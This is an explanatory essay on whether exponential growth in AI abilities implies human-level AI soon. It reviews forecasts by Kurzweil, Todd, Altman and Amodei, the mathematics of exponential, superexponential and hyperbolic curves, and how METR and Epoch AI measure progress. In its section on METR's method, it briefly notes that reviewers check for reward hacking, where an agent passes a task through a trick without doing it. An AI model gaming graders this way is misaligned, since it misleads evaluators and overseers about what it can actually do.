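# The knee of the exponential: does recent AI progress mean that human-level general intelligence is close?

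## What is the argument that human-level AI is close?

Human-level artificial intelligence is, roughly, software that can do most mental work as well as people do. Experts disagree about when it will arrive and, to some extent, about what would count. One argument that has become common, and that the heads of several leading AI companies now make in public, is that AI abilities have grown exponentially, the steep part of the curve has arrived, and so machines will reach human-level general intelligence within years. A quantity that grows exponentially increases by the same percentage in each period, so it doubles at a regular interval, called the doubling time.

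### The machines and the yardsticks

The argument today is mostly about large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it in stages. During pretraining, they show it trillions of fragments of text, compare its prediction of each next fragment with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. The pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better.

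In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts a task, a person or an automatic check grades the attempt, and the developers adjust the parameters to make well-graded attempts more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this method because a computer can often check the answer immediately. Since 2024, companies have used it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. A reasoning model given a memory and tools, such as a web browser, becomes an agent that can carry out a long chain of actions toward a goal.

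Both stages use a great deal of computing power, or compute. Performance improves in a fairly regular way as compute grows, and researchers call these patterns scaling laws.

Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, consists of science questions that people with a PhD in the field can mostly answer and other people mostly can't, even with half an hour of web searching. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, notes that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them. Benchmarks also become less useful when their questions leak into training data. The evaluation group METR instead measures an AI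 agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which METR expects the agent to succeed a given share of the time, usually half. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it.

"Human-level" needs a definition too. Sarma and colleagues use "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of fields. Surveys of AI researchers instead use "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which means unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI is a much stricter standard. A system that did most paid work well but could not repair a boiler might be AGI but would not be HLMI. Many people who say human-level AI is close use neither definition, so it matters what each of them is predicting.

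### Four premises and the objections to them

Stated as premises, the argument looks like this:

1. AI abilities have grown exponentially.
2. The growth will last some years more.
3. If it lasts, it will carry AI past the human level on general work.
4. People who judge the future by the small gains of the past will be surprised.

The conclusion depends on the first three claims. The fourth is about psychology and explains why so many people would fail to see that human-level AI was close, if it were.

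The claim that abilities have grown exponentially is hard to test because ability has no natural unit. A test score cannot pass 100 percent, so it cannot grow exponentially for long. A time horizon can keep doubling, but a model with twice the horizon is not necessarily twice as able. The same set of models can form a straight line or a steep curve, depending on the choice of vertical axis. Inputs such as compute and money are much easier to measure.

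Critics of the claim that the growth will last point out that most growth doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* sums up this objection as "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids", and grants that it is technically true. A sigmoid, or logistic curve, starts out like an exponential and then flattens toward a ceiling. Cases in an epidemic follow this curve. They multiply until most people have caught the disease, then level off because few people are left to infect. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, calls ignoring this point the "trillion pound baby fallacy". A baby born at seven and a half pounds may double in weight in its first four months, and if it kept doubling at that rate, it would weigh more than a trillion pounds by the age of thirteen. Marcus expects AI to run into limits too, such as shortages of energy and chips.

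Even if the trend lasts, it may not carry over to work in general. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that METR took its tasks mainly from software engineering. The trend might extend to other mental work but not to jobs that require someone to act in the physical world or collect data from it. The same post adds that METR's data had so far shown a speedup and no slowdown. A related worry is that reinforcement learning needs results that someone can grade, while much office work is vague, long and full of context that nobody has written down. And if programming takes up half of an engineer's time, a tool that makes programming ten times faster makes the engineer less than twice as productive.

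Exponential growth can surprise people by falling short of their expectations as well as by exceeding them. Investors in the internet boom of the late 1990s knew about exponential growth, but they still bid share prices far above what it could justify. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), gives this example. It is a useful concession because the inventor Ray Kurzweil did more than almost anyone to popularize the exponential argument.

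### Kurzweil's version

Kurzweil illustrates the argument with a lake where the lily pads double in number every few days. For months the owner sees only small patches, and with less than 1 percent of the water covered he decides it is safe to go on holiday. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, so when he comes home a few weeks later they cover the whole lake and his fish are dead. Kurzweil calls the owner's way of thinking the "intuitive linear" view. People assume that change will continue at the pace they have just experienced, and over a short stretch an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He also gives real cases, such as the internet, which sceptics dismissed in the mid-1980s when it had only tens of thousands of nodes, although the number was doubling every year. In 2005 he thought that technology as a whole was just reaching the "knee of the curve", his name for the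 stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable.

Kurzweil's dates rest mostly on hardware. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation. Kurzweil estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ computations per second. By extending the trends in computer prices and spending, he concluded that industry would build at least that much new capacity every year by the early 2030s, and about a billion times as much by the mid-2040s. He therefore set 2045 as the date of the "Singularity", the point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected human-level AI earlier, with computers passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, by the end of the 2020s.

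Kurzweil knew that hardware would not be enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, on the grounds that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were each doubling about once a year. AI Impacts points out that he never compares the pace of software with the pace of hardware in years, so the argument does not establish that the two would be ready at the same time.

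### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

Twenty years later, advocates could extrapolate from the performance of working AI systems. Benjamin Todd, who had been writing about AGI since 2014, did this in detail in March 2025. He used "AGI" to mean, roughly, AI that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks, which excludes physical work.

Todd began with the inputs. The compute used to train leading models had grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms made each unit of compute about three times as effective every year. Together, these gave a twelvefold annual increase in what he called effective compute. If that continued, by around 2028 someone would have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. He estimated that the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had been equally large. GPT-2, released in 2019, could just about stay on topic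 for a couple of paragraphs.

He then cited test results. GPT-4 had done only slightly better than guessing on GPQA Diamond in 2023, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 70 percent in late 2024, about level with people who hold PhDs in the subjects tested. On METR's tasks, AI had gone from doing jobs that take a human expert a couple of seconds in 2020 to ones that take almost an hour in 2024. If that trend continued, AI would be doing jobs that take several weeks by 2028.

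Todd also explained why agents might suddenly become much more useful even if their reliability improved only gradually. Suppose booking a hotel takes an agent twenty steps. If it gets each step right 90 percent of the time, it completes the booking about 12 percent of the time (0.9 to the 20th power). At 99 percent per step, it succeeds about 82 percent of the time.

In his version, unlike the others, the second premise holds only for a limited time. He expected money, electricity, chips and trained researchers to begin running short between 2028 and 2032. By then, either AI would be good enough to speed up AI research, or progress would slow a good deal. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, but admitted that on different days he might say anything from 30 to 80 percent.

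### The argument from inside the companies

The other prominent statements come from people who work at AI companies and have a commercial stake in the forecast. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, made stronger claims than Todd with less measurement to support them. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence. He expected systems that produce novel insights to arrive in 2026 and thought that robots able to do tasks in the real world might follow in 2027. His evidence was largely the progress already made, plus scientists' reports that AI had made them two or three times more productive.

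The argument depends more on feedback loops. AI helps researchers build better AI, its revenue funds more data centres, and robots may eventually build other robots. Altman wrote that exponential progress always looks vertical ahead and flat behind, "but it's one smooth curve", and that living through it would probably feel manageable.

Julian Schrittwieser's central point was that people fail to understand exponential growth. He had worked on the game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero at DeepMind before moving to Anthropic, and he published his post, "Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again", on September 27, 2025. According to the trade site PPC Land, he was responding to a wave of claims that AI progress had stalled, and he cited several evaluations that showed continued exponential improvement. He compared the mood to early 2020, when politicians and journalists failed to grasp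 the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic even though the trend in cases had already made it obvious. Todd had made the same comparison six months earlier.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has made this argument several times in 2026 and attached probabilities to it. He predicts "powerful AI", which is a higher bar than AGI in some respects. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published in January, describes it as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, which can use a computer as a remote worker does and carry out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. Millions of copies could run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. It has no body, but it can operate machines through a computer. His main evidence is the scaling laws, which he and his co-founders were among the first to document. According to these laws, models get predictably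 better at essentially every measurable cognitive skill when they are trained with more compute and on more tasks.

The central claim of Amodei's essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), is that if the exponential continues, AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years at most. He grants that the continuation "is not certain" but adds that the trend has a ten-year record.

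In February Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was most surprised by the public's failure to notice how near the end was. By "the end" he meant the arrival of the powerful AI he had described, not a halt in growth. He said AI had climbed from the level of a smart high school student to that of a smart college student, and then to the beginnings of professional work. He gave powerful AI a 90 percent chance of arriving within ten years, and his hunch, which he held at about 50/50, was that it would take one to three. He also said that AGI was not here yet. His most serious doubt was about work that is hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he thought that skills learned on checkable tasks were already carrying over.

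Patel also objected that he still hires people for text-based jobs that ought to suit a language model, because an employee gets better over months of feedback and a model does not. Amodei answered that a model might not need to. It starts with far broader knowledge than any employee and can take in about a million words of material at a time, which together might be enough. He also thought developers had a good chance of solving learning on the job within a year or two.

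By June, Amodei had shortened the time that the scaling laws would need to hold. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI is likely if they hold "for only a year or two longer". As evidence of rapid progress, he wrote that models could hardly produce one sensible line of code four years earlier, but by 2026 were doing most of the programming at the big AI developers. He applied the fourth premise to governments, arguing that officials who looked only at AI's current abilities saw something like the latest consumer app. In September he was calling the exponential a "warning sign that we need to slow down", in the words of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

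By then, other company heads were saying that the change they had forecast was already under way. Elon Musk declared in the summer that "we are in the Singularity", as reported in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). According to the same article, the feedback loop was only partly closed by August. AI was helping to build its successors, but people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure.

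## Does an exponential curve have a knee?

The bend in a graph of exponential growth comes from the choice of axes. The quantity grows at the same percentage rate throughout. People who say that AI has reached the steep part of the curve usually picture a line that runs almost flat, bends upward, and then climbs nearly vertically. Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* prints a graph of this kind with the bend labelled "Knee of curve".

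### Why the bend moves

An exponential curve follows the formula

y = a·e^(kt)

where t is time, a is the size of the quantity at time zero, e is a constant of about 2.718, and k is the growth rate. The quantity doubles every 0.69/k years (0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2), so a growth rate of 10 percent a year gives a doubling time of about seven years. Sliding along the curve by s years changes the formula to

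a·e^(k(t+s)) = e^(ks) · a·e^(kt)

which is the original curve multiplied by a fixed number. Shifting the curve in time therefore has exactly the same effect as rescaling the vertical axis.

A quantity that starts at 1 in the year 2000 and doubles every year passes a million by 2020. On a graph from 2000 to 2020, the curve looks flat for about fifteen years and then shoots up. A graph from 2010 to 2030 has exactly the same shape, but the numbers on the vertical axis are 1,024 times as large. The knee, where the curve seems to bend, therefore appears ten years later on the second graph.

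Suppose the curve seems to take off when it reaches a tenth of its final height. Multiplying by ten takes 3.3 doublings, so the take-off always comes 3.3 doublings before the right-hand edge. On the graph that ends in 2020, it comes in 2016. If the same graph runs on to 2030, the take-off moves to 2026, and everything up to 2020 shrinks to less than a thousandth of the graph's height. So anyone who plots such a quantity up to the present will seem to be just past the knee, as long as the graph covers more than the few doublings needed for the bend to show.

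In 2006, the technology writer Kevin Kelly made this point in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, published on The Technium. He included a set of graphs by Philip Winston, in which the curve appeared to go vertical after 30 years. When Winston added ten more years, the part that had looked vertical was at the bottom of the graph, and the curve appeared to go vertical near the new end instead.

One candidate for the knee is the point where the curve bends most sharply, which on an exponential is where the slope is about 0.71. But the slope depends on the units. If the curve plots a sum of money, changing the vertical axis from dollars to thousands of dollars moves the sharpest bend ten doublings later.

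The illusion disappears on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Taking logarithms of the formula gives ln y = ln a + kt, a straight line with slope k. A lasting bend on this kind of graph means that the growth rate has changed.

The physicist Theodore Modis raised the same objection in *The Singularity Myth* (2006). He drew one exponential at four vertical scales, and the apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7. In his view, where observers see a knee depends on what level they consider high. He still tried to locate one, assuming that all real growth eventually levels off. In three cases, he found the knee at 3 to 28 percent of the final ceiling. If that range holds generally, anything now at its knee will grow less than a hundredfold before leveling off.

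This estimate is a poor guide to how much growth remains because Modis had to place the knees by eye. He put the knee of world population at around 1950, when population was 28 percent of an assumed ceiling of 9 billion, but he noted that some historians would put it in the middle of the seventeenth century, when population was 8 percent of that ceiling.

### Whether history fits the curve

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, doubted that history followed Kurzweil's curves. In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), he asked whether Kurzweil was choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. A pessimist could plot Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and a run of bad luck with Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was dying out. Lanier also recalled the mood of the 1960s, when someone could have plotted 1776, the Civil War, women's suffrage, civil rights and the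 movements that followed, and shown moral progress accelerating toward a singularity in about 1969.

Lanier accepted that exponential processes exist, but thought they were local and ran into limits. He gave the example of dinosaurs, which grew larger in a sort of arms race. Someone extrapolating that trend might have predicted dinosaurs tall enough to touch the moon. He added that computers could get bigger and faster without computer science improving at the same rate.

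Kurzweil answered in *One Half of an Argument* (2001) that the trends became clearer as he added more data points. He thought dinosaurs were a bad comparison, because greater size may or may not help an animal, while cheaper computing is always an advantage. He agreed that each technology eventually levels off. But when engineers could not shrink vacuum tubes any further, they turned to transistors, and such replacements had kept computing growing exponentially through five technologies. He said software was also improving exponentially, although he estimated that programmers' productivity doubled only about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled about every year.

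The reply is stronger for computing than for history in general. Kurzweil's computing graph plots 49 machines by their speed per thousand dollars, which other people can check. His graphs of milestones since the beginning of the universe are much less reliable. Modis, who had compiled the data for them, wrote that one of his fourteen lists consisted of his own guesses and that he had added the dates to another, which had come without any. According to Modis, Kurzweil then added a fifteenth list that averaged thirteen of the others, and presented all fifteen as independent.

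### A threshold that matters

The knee could still be a threshold in the real world, which a steady exponential crosses without changing pace. Kurzweil's own usage makes most sense read this way. In his *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (2006), he granted Kelly that "an exponential looks the same everywhere", but said that growth becomes explosive once it reaches levels that transform the world. When the early internet grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it grew from 10 million to 80 million, also three doublings, with much greater consequences.

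The lily pads in Kurzweil's parable are a disaster because the lake is finite. On a lake a thousand times larger, they would have doubled another ten times before the owner lost his fish.

For AI, the obvious threshold is human performance at some kind of work. To show that AI is near that threshold, a forecaster needs a quantity with a steady doubling time and a threshold set in advance in the same units. The number of doublings left is then log₂(threshold ÷ current level), so a system that falls short by a factor of 32 is five doublings away. The forecaster also needs separate evidence that something important changes at the threshold, because the growth curve can't show this.

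The logarithm makes the date fairly insensitive to errors in the threshold. If the true threshold is a hundred times higher than the forecaster thought, the date moves back by only about 6.6 doubling times. Kurzweil used this in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) to defend his rough estimate of the brain's computing capacity, writing that even if it was wrong by orders of magnitude, his dates would move by relatively few years. But if human-level work also depends on something other than the quantity being plotted, no number of doublings will guarantee it.

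### A jump in the growth rate

A curve can also have a real corner, where the growth rate rises from one steady value to another. On a logarithmic axis, this trend break looks like two straight lines with different slopes. People who say that AI progress has recently sped up usually mean this kind of break.

The graph of human population has a corner too, although the curves on either side of it bend upward. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, fitted curves to population estimates from 10,000 BCE to 2023. One curve fits the data until about 1700, and a much steeper one fits the data after that. Where they cross, in 1693, the number of people added each year roughly quadrupled. Yakovenko attributes the change to the start of the Industrial Revolution and the move to fossil fuels.

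Evidence of a trend break requires data covering several doublings on both sides of the supposed corner. Two lines must also fit clearly better than one, even after allowing for the analyst's freedom to choose where the corner goes, and the faster growth must last. If one unusually good AI model appears and progress then returns to its old pace, the line moves up but gets no steeper. Even a real break doesn't imply further acceleration, since growth after the corner may be exponential again, at a constant faster rate.

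### Growth that keeps accelerating

In superexponential growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking. The simplest example is a hyperbola:

y = C/(T − t)

Here C is a constant and T is a fixed date. The value of y doubles each time T − t halves, so the doubling time is always half the time left before T. With 100 years left, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 25 and the third 12.5. Infinitely many doublings fit into the century, so y goes to infinity at T. Mathematicians call this a singularity. An exponential has no singularity, because it is finite at every date.

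Hyperbolic growth can come from a feedback loop. A quantity grows exponentially if its growth rate is proportional to its size, and hyperbolically if the rate is proportional to the square of its size. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), the roboticist Hans Moravec showed that any power above one leads to a singularity, although one only slightly above one puts it far in the future.

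Moravec had applied the idea to computing in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). If people make discoveries at a steady pace and each discovery multiplies computer speed by a fixed factor, computer speed grows exponentially. If computers make the discoveries instead, at a rate proportional to their own speed, their speed grows hyperbolically. He considered this model too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete instead of adding to their benefits. If speed grows only in proportion to knowledge, it grows exponentially even when computers make the discoveries.

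Growth can also be superexponential without having a singularity. Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that the computing power a dollar could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was now doubling about every year. He fitted these data with a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. By his formula, the doubling time was about four years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, and would fall to about four months by 2100 without ever reaching zero. Modis thought this forecast was naive. In his view, the pattern came from dividing performance by price, and both would level off. Kurzweil also derived formulas for hyperbolic growth in the appendix to his 2005 book, but *singularity as phase transition* (2011) points out that he dismissed them because infinite knowledge was hard to imagine in a world of finite resources.

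On a logarithmic axis, superexponential growth bends upward along its whole length because each doubling takes less time than the last. Yakovenko used a sharper test for hyperbolic growth. Since 1/y equals (T − t)/C, a plot of 1/y against time should fall in a straight line and reach zero at T.

Both tests need a long run of data. With 100 years left before the singularity, a hyperbola's doubling time falls only from 50 years to 45 over a decade, and Moravec noted that the curve might look exponential at one stage. The date of the singularity, T, is also hard to estimate. Yakovenko describes an earlier analysis of world population that tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 for T, and the data looked roughly hyperbolic with all three.

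The computer scientist Ed Felten argued in Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or human society grows superexponentially. The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected in the comments that population growth had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, and then 1 percent. He was right about the history, but he also expected growth to slow eventually.

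In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to nearly 2,000 years of population estimates and found that it reached infinity on November 13, 2026. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and the margin of error was five and a half years either way. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the equation gave fairly accurate figures until about 1993, after which population fell increasingly below the curve. For 2016, the equation gave about 18 billion people, more than twice the real number. When the predicted date arrived, the world had just over 8 billion people, and many countries were worried about low birth rates. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

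## How fast have AI abilities grown?

To test whether AI abilities have grown exponentially, researchers need a quantity that can keep doubling. They most often cite the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) because it was unclear what rising benchmark scores meant for real work, whereas hours of human labour are a familiar unit. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

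### How METR measures a time horizon

METR starts with a set of tasks, 228 in the current version, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has a clear goal that a program can check. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives examples. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as a question about the syntax of a programming language. It takes about eight hours to speed up a tool for testing share-trading strategies by rewriting parts of it to run on a graphics chip. One of the hardest tasks, which takes about 30 hours, is to fix the software that steers a four-wheeled robot so that the robot follows curved paths quickly even when its wheels slip.

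METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the n successful times (the nth root of their product), which one very slow person raises less than an ordinary average. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that the people it times know much less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who knew the project well might need less.

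METR then gives a model tools and runs the resulting agent six times on each task, with limits on time and on the amount of text it can process. Each run counts as a success or a failure. Reviewers check for reward hacking, where an agent gets a passing grade through a trick without doing the task, and correct the scores when they find it.

Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. It assumes that an agent's chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer, along a logistic curve:

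p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability. Since σ(0) is one half, the agent has an even chance of success when t equals h. The fitted values of h and β are the ones that make the observed successes and failures most likely. In a March note, METR (2026) explains that some tasks come in families of up to twenty similar ones, so each task in a large family gets less weight.

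The fitted curve also gives the horizon for other success rates. For 80 percent, it is h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the formula for p simplifies to h/(h + t), and the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would then succeed on 80 percent of its attempts at two-hour tasks and a third of its attempts at sixteen-hour tasks. Real curves can be much shallower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50 percent horizon of about twelve hours but an 80 percent horizon of only about one hour.

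The 50 percent success rate is an average over tasks that differ a lot. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's original estimate. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

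### Seven years of measurements

The table gives METR's estimates for some of the leading models since 2019. Most of the figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the current set of tasks in January 2026. The GPT-2 figure is from Lee, and the Opus 4.6 figure is from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
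|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

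METR calculates the intervals by drawing random samples from its task families, tasks and runs, refitting the curve to each sample, and measuring how much the horizon varies. The January figures for the newest models are probably a little high, because in March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent, and Opus 4.6's fell from fourteen and a half hours to twelve.

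From GPT-2 to Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 21,600-fold, which is between fourteen and fifteen doublings in seven years. METR fitted its trend line in January, before Opus 4.6 came out. Over the whole period, the line has a doubling time of 196.5 days, or about 3.6-fold growth a year. For models released since 2023, the doubling time is 130.8 days (confidence interval 107 to 161 days), or almost sevenfold growth a year.

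The choice of tasks accounts for some of this faster pace. With its earlier set of 170 tasks, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days since 2023. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new set is better, but nobody can say what the right mixture of software tasks would be.

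The doubling time is still much more certain than any single horizon. The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation. If METR's timings were all too high or too low by as much as one person's time typically differs from another's, the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task really takes half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the horizons still double at the same rate. The trend would change only if the size of the error depended on the length of the task. That could have happened if METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest programmers, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check whether it did.

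METR also tested other curves in March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted the horizons much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. The test has little bearing on the recent pace, however, because five of the seven models in the table came out around that time or later.

### Why the measure is running out

Lee's example of a saturated benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from history to genetics. When researchers published it in 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, and leading models have scored between 88 and 93 percent since 2024. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much higher by answering correctly, and the remaining differences between leading models could be due to chance. Companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores.

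METR's measure fails differently, because estimating an agent's time horizon requires tasks that the agent usually fails as well as tasks it usually completes. If the agent completes nearly all of them, METR can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and the top of the confidence interval rises sharply. Cotra, who works at METR, reports that the task set had 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to eight or 20.

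The long tasks also have the least reliable lengths. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Its analysis suggests that 80 percent of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are probably overestimated, because the most extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. METR's rough correction for this lowered the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, but the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60 percent.

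Near the limit of what METR's tasks can measure, failing easy tasks can make a model look better. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed tasks that take people less than fifteen minutes. When METR replaced those failures with successes, the model's estimated horizon fell from twelve hours to nine. The failures had flattened the curve fitted to its success rate, and a flatter curve stays above 50 percent for longer. Other reasonable ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35 percent. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut the horizon of Opus 4.6 to about seven hours, almost entirely because it had done so well on a handful of machine-learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

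These results still fall within the published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but that interval is too wide to help much in judging whether one model continues the trend or breaks it. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR thought the model was roughly on trend, partly because of evidence Anthropic shared.

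Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many of the people qualified to try it would also have to leave their jobs.

It is also unclear what a very long task would measure. One person has to debug a failing test, because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person a month can usually be split among several people working at once. Cotra suspects that most software projects lasting many months are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks. If so, agents that could reliably complete 80-hour tasks might handle projects of any size by dividing them up, and further doublings of the horizon would mean little. She doubts this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed instead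 measuring how long a large team would need.

METR updated its evaluations on November 20. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were growing fast and becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article.

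### One score from many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI deals with saturation by combining benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on its results across many tests. The method resembles the one that exam boards use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch assumes that each model has an ability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, which determines how sharply scores rise with ability. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

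σ(α(C − D))

and chooses the values that best match all the known results at once.

This lets Epoch compare models that never took the same test. Suppose an old model and a middling one both took an easy benchmark, and the middling one and a new one both took a hard benchmark. The easy benchmark shows how far the middling model is ahead of the old one, and the hard benchmark shows how far the new model is ahead of the middling one. Adding the two gaps gives the new model's lead over the old one. When a benchmark saturates, Epoch can add a harder one and keep the same scale, as long as enough models have taken both.

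The numbers on the scale are arbitrary. Adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences in ECI are therefore meaningless, just as 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as 10. Exponential growth means growth by a constant percentage, so the ECI can't meaningfully grow exponentially, and its growth has to be described in points per year.

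### How the unit changes the curve

A steady rise in the ECI and an exponential rise in the time horizon can describe the same progress. The two formulas have the same form, but the one for the time horizon uses log h in place of a model's ability and log t in place of a task's difficulty. If the ECI rises linearly with the logarithm of the horizon, each gain of a given number of points multiplies the horizon by the same factor. For example, if ten points doubled the horizon, thirty points would multiply it by eight.

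Some forecasters use this relationship to estimate horizons that METR can no longer measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives one such estimate, an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1. He thinks it is far too high, because OpenAI's estimate from its internal work was 133 times shorter. The conversion is risky because it extends a relationship that held for weaker models and short tasks to a range where METR has almost no data.

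Progress can also look like an S-curve. The next table follows an imaginary agent whose horizon keeps doubling, with β set to 1.

| Time horizon | Doublings so far | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0 | 20% |
| 30 minutes | 1 | 33% |
| 1 hour | 2 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 3 | 67% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 80% |
| 8 hours | 5 | 89% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 94% |

The first column grows exponentially, the second grows in a straight line, and the third rises fastest in the middle and then levels off. Someone who saw only the horizons would think that progress was accelerating rapidly, but the last few success rates alone would suggest that it was coming to an end.

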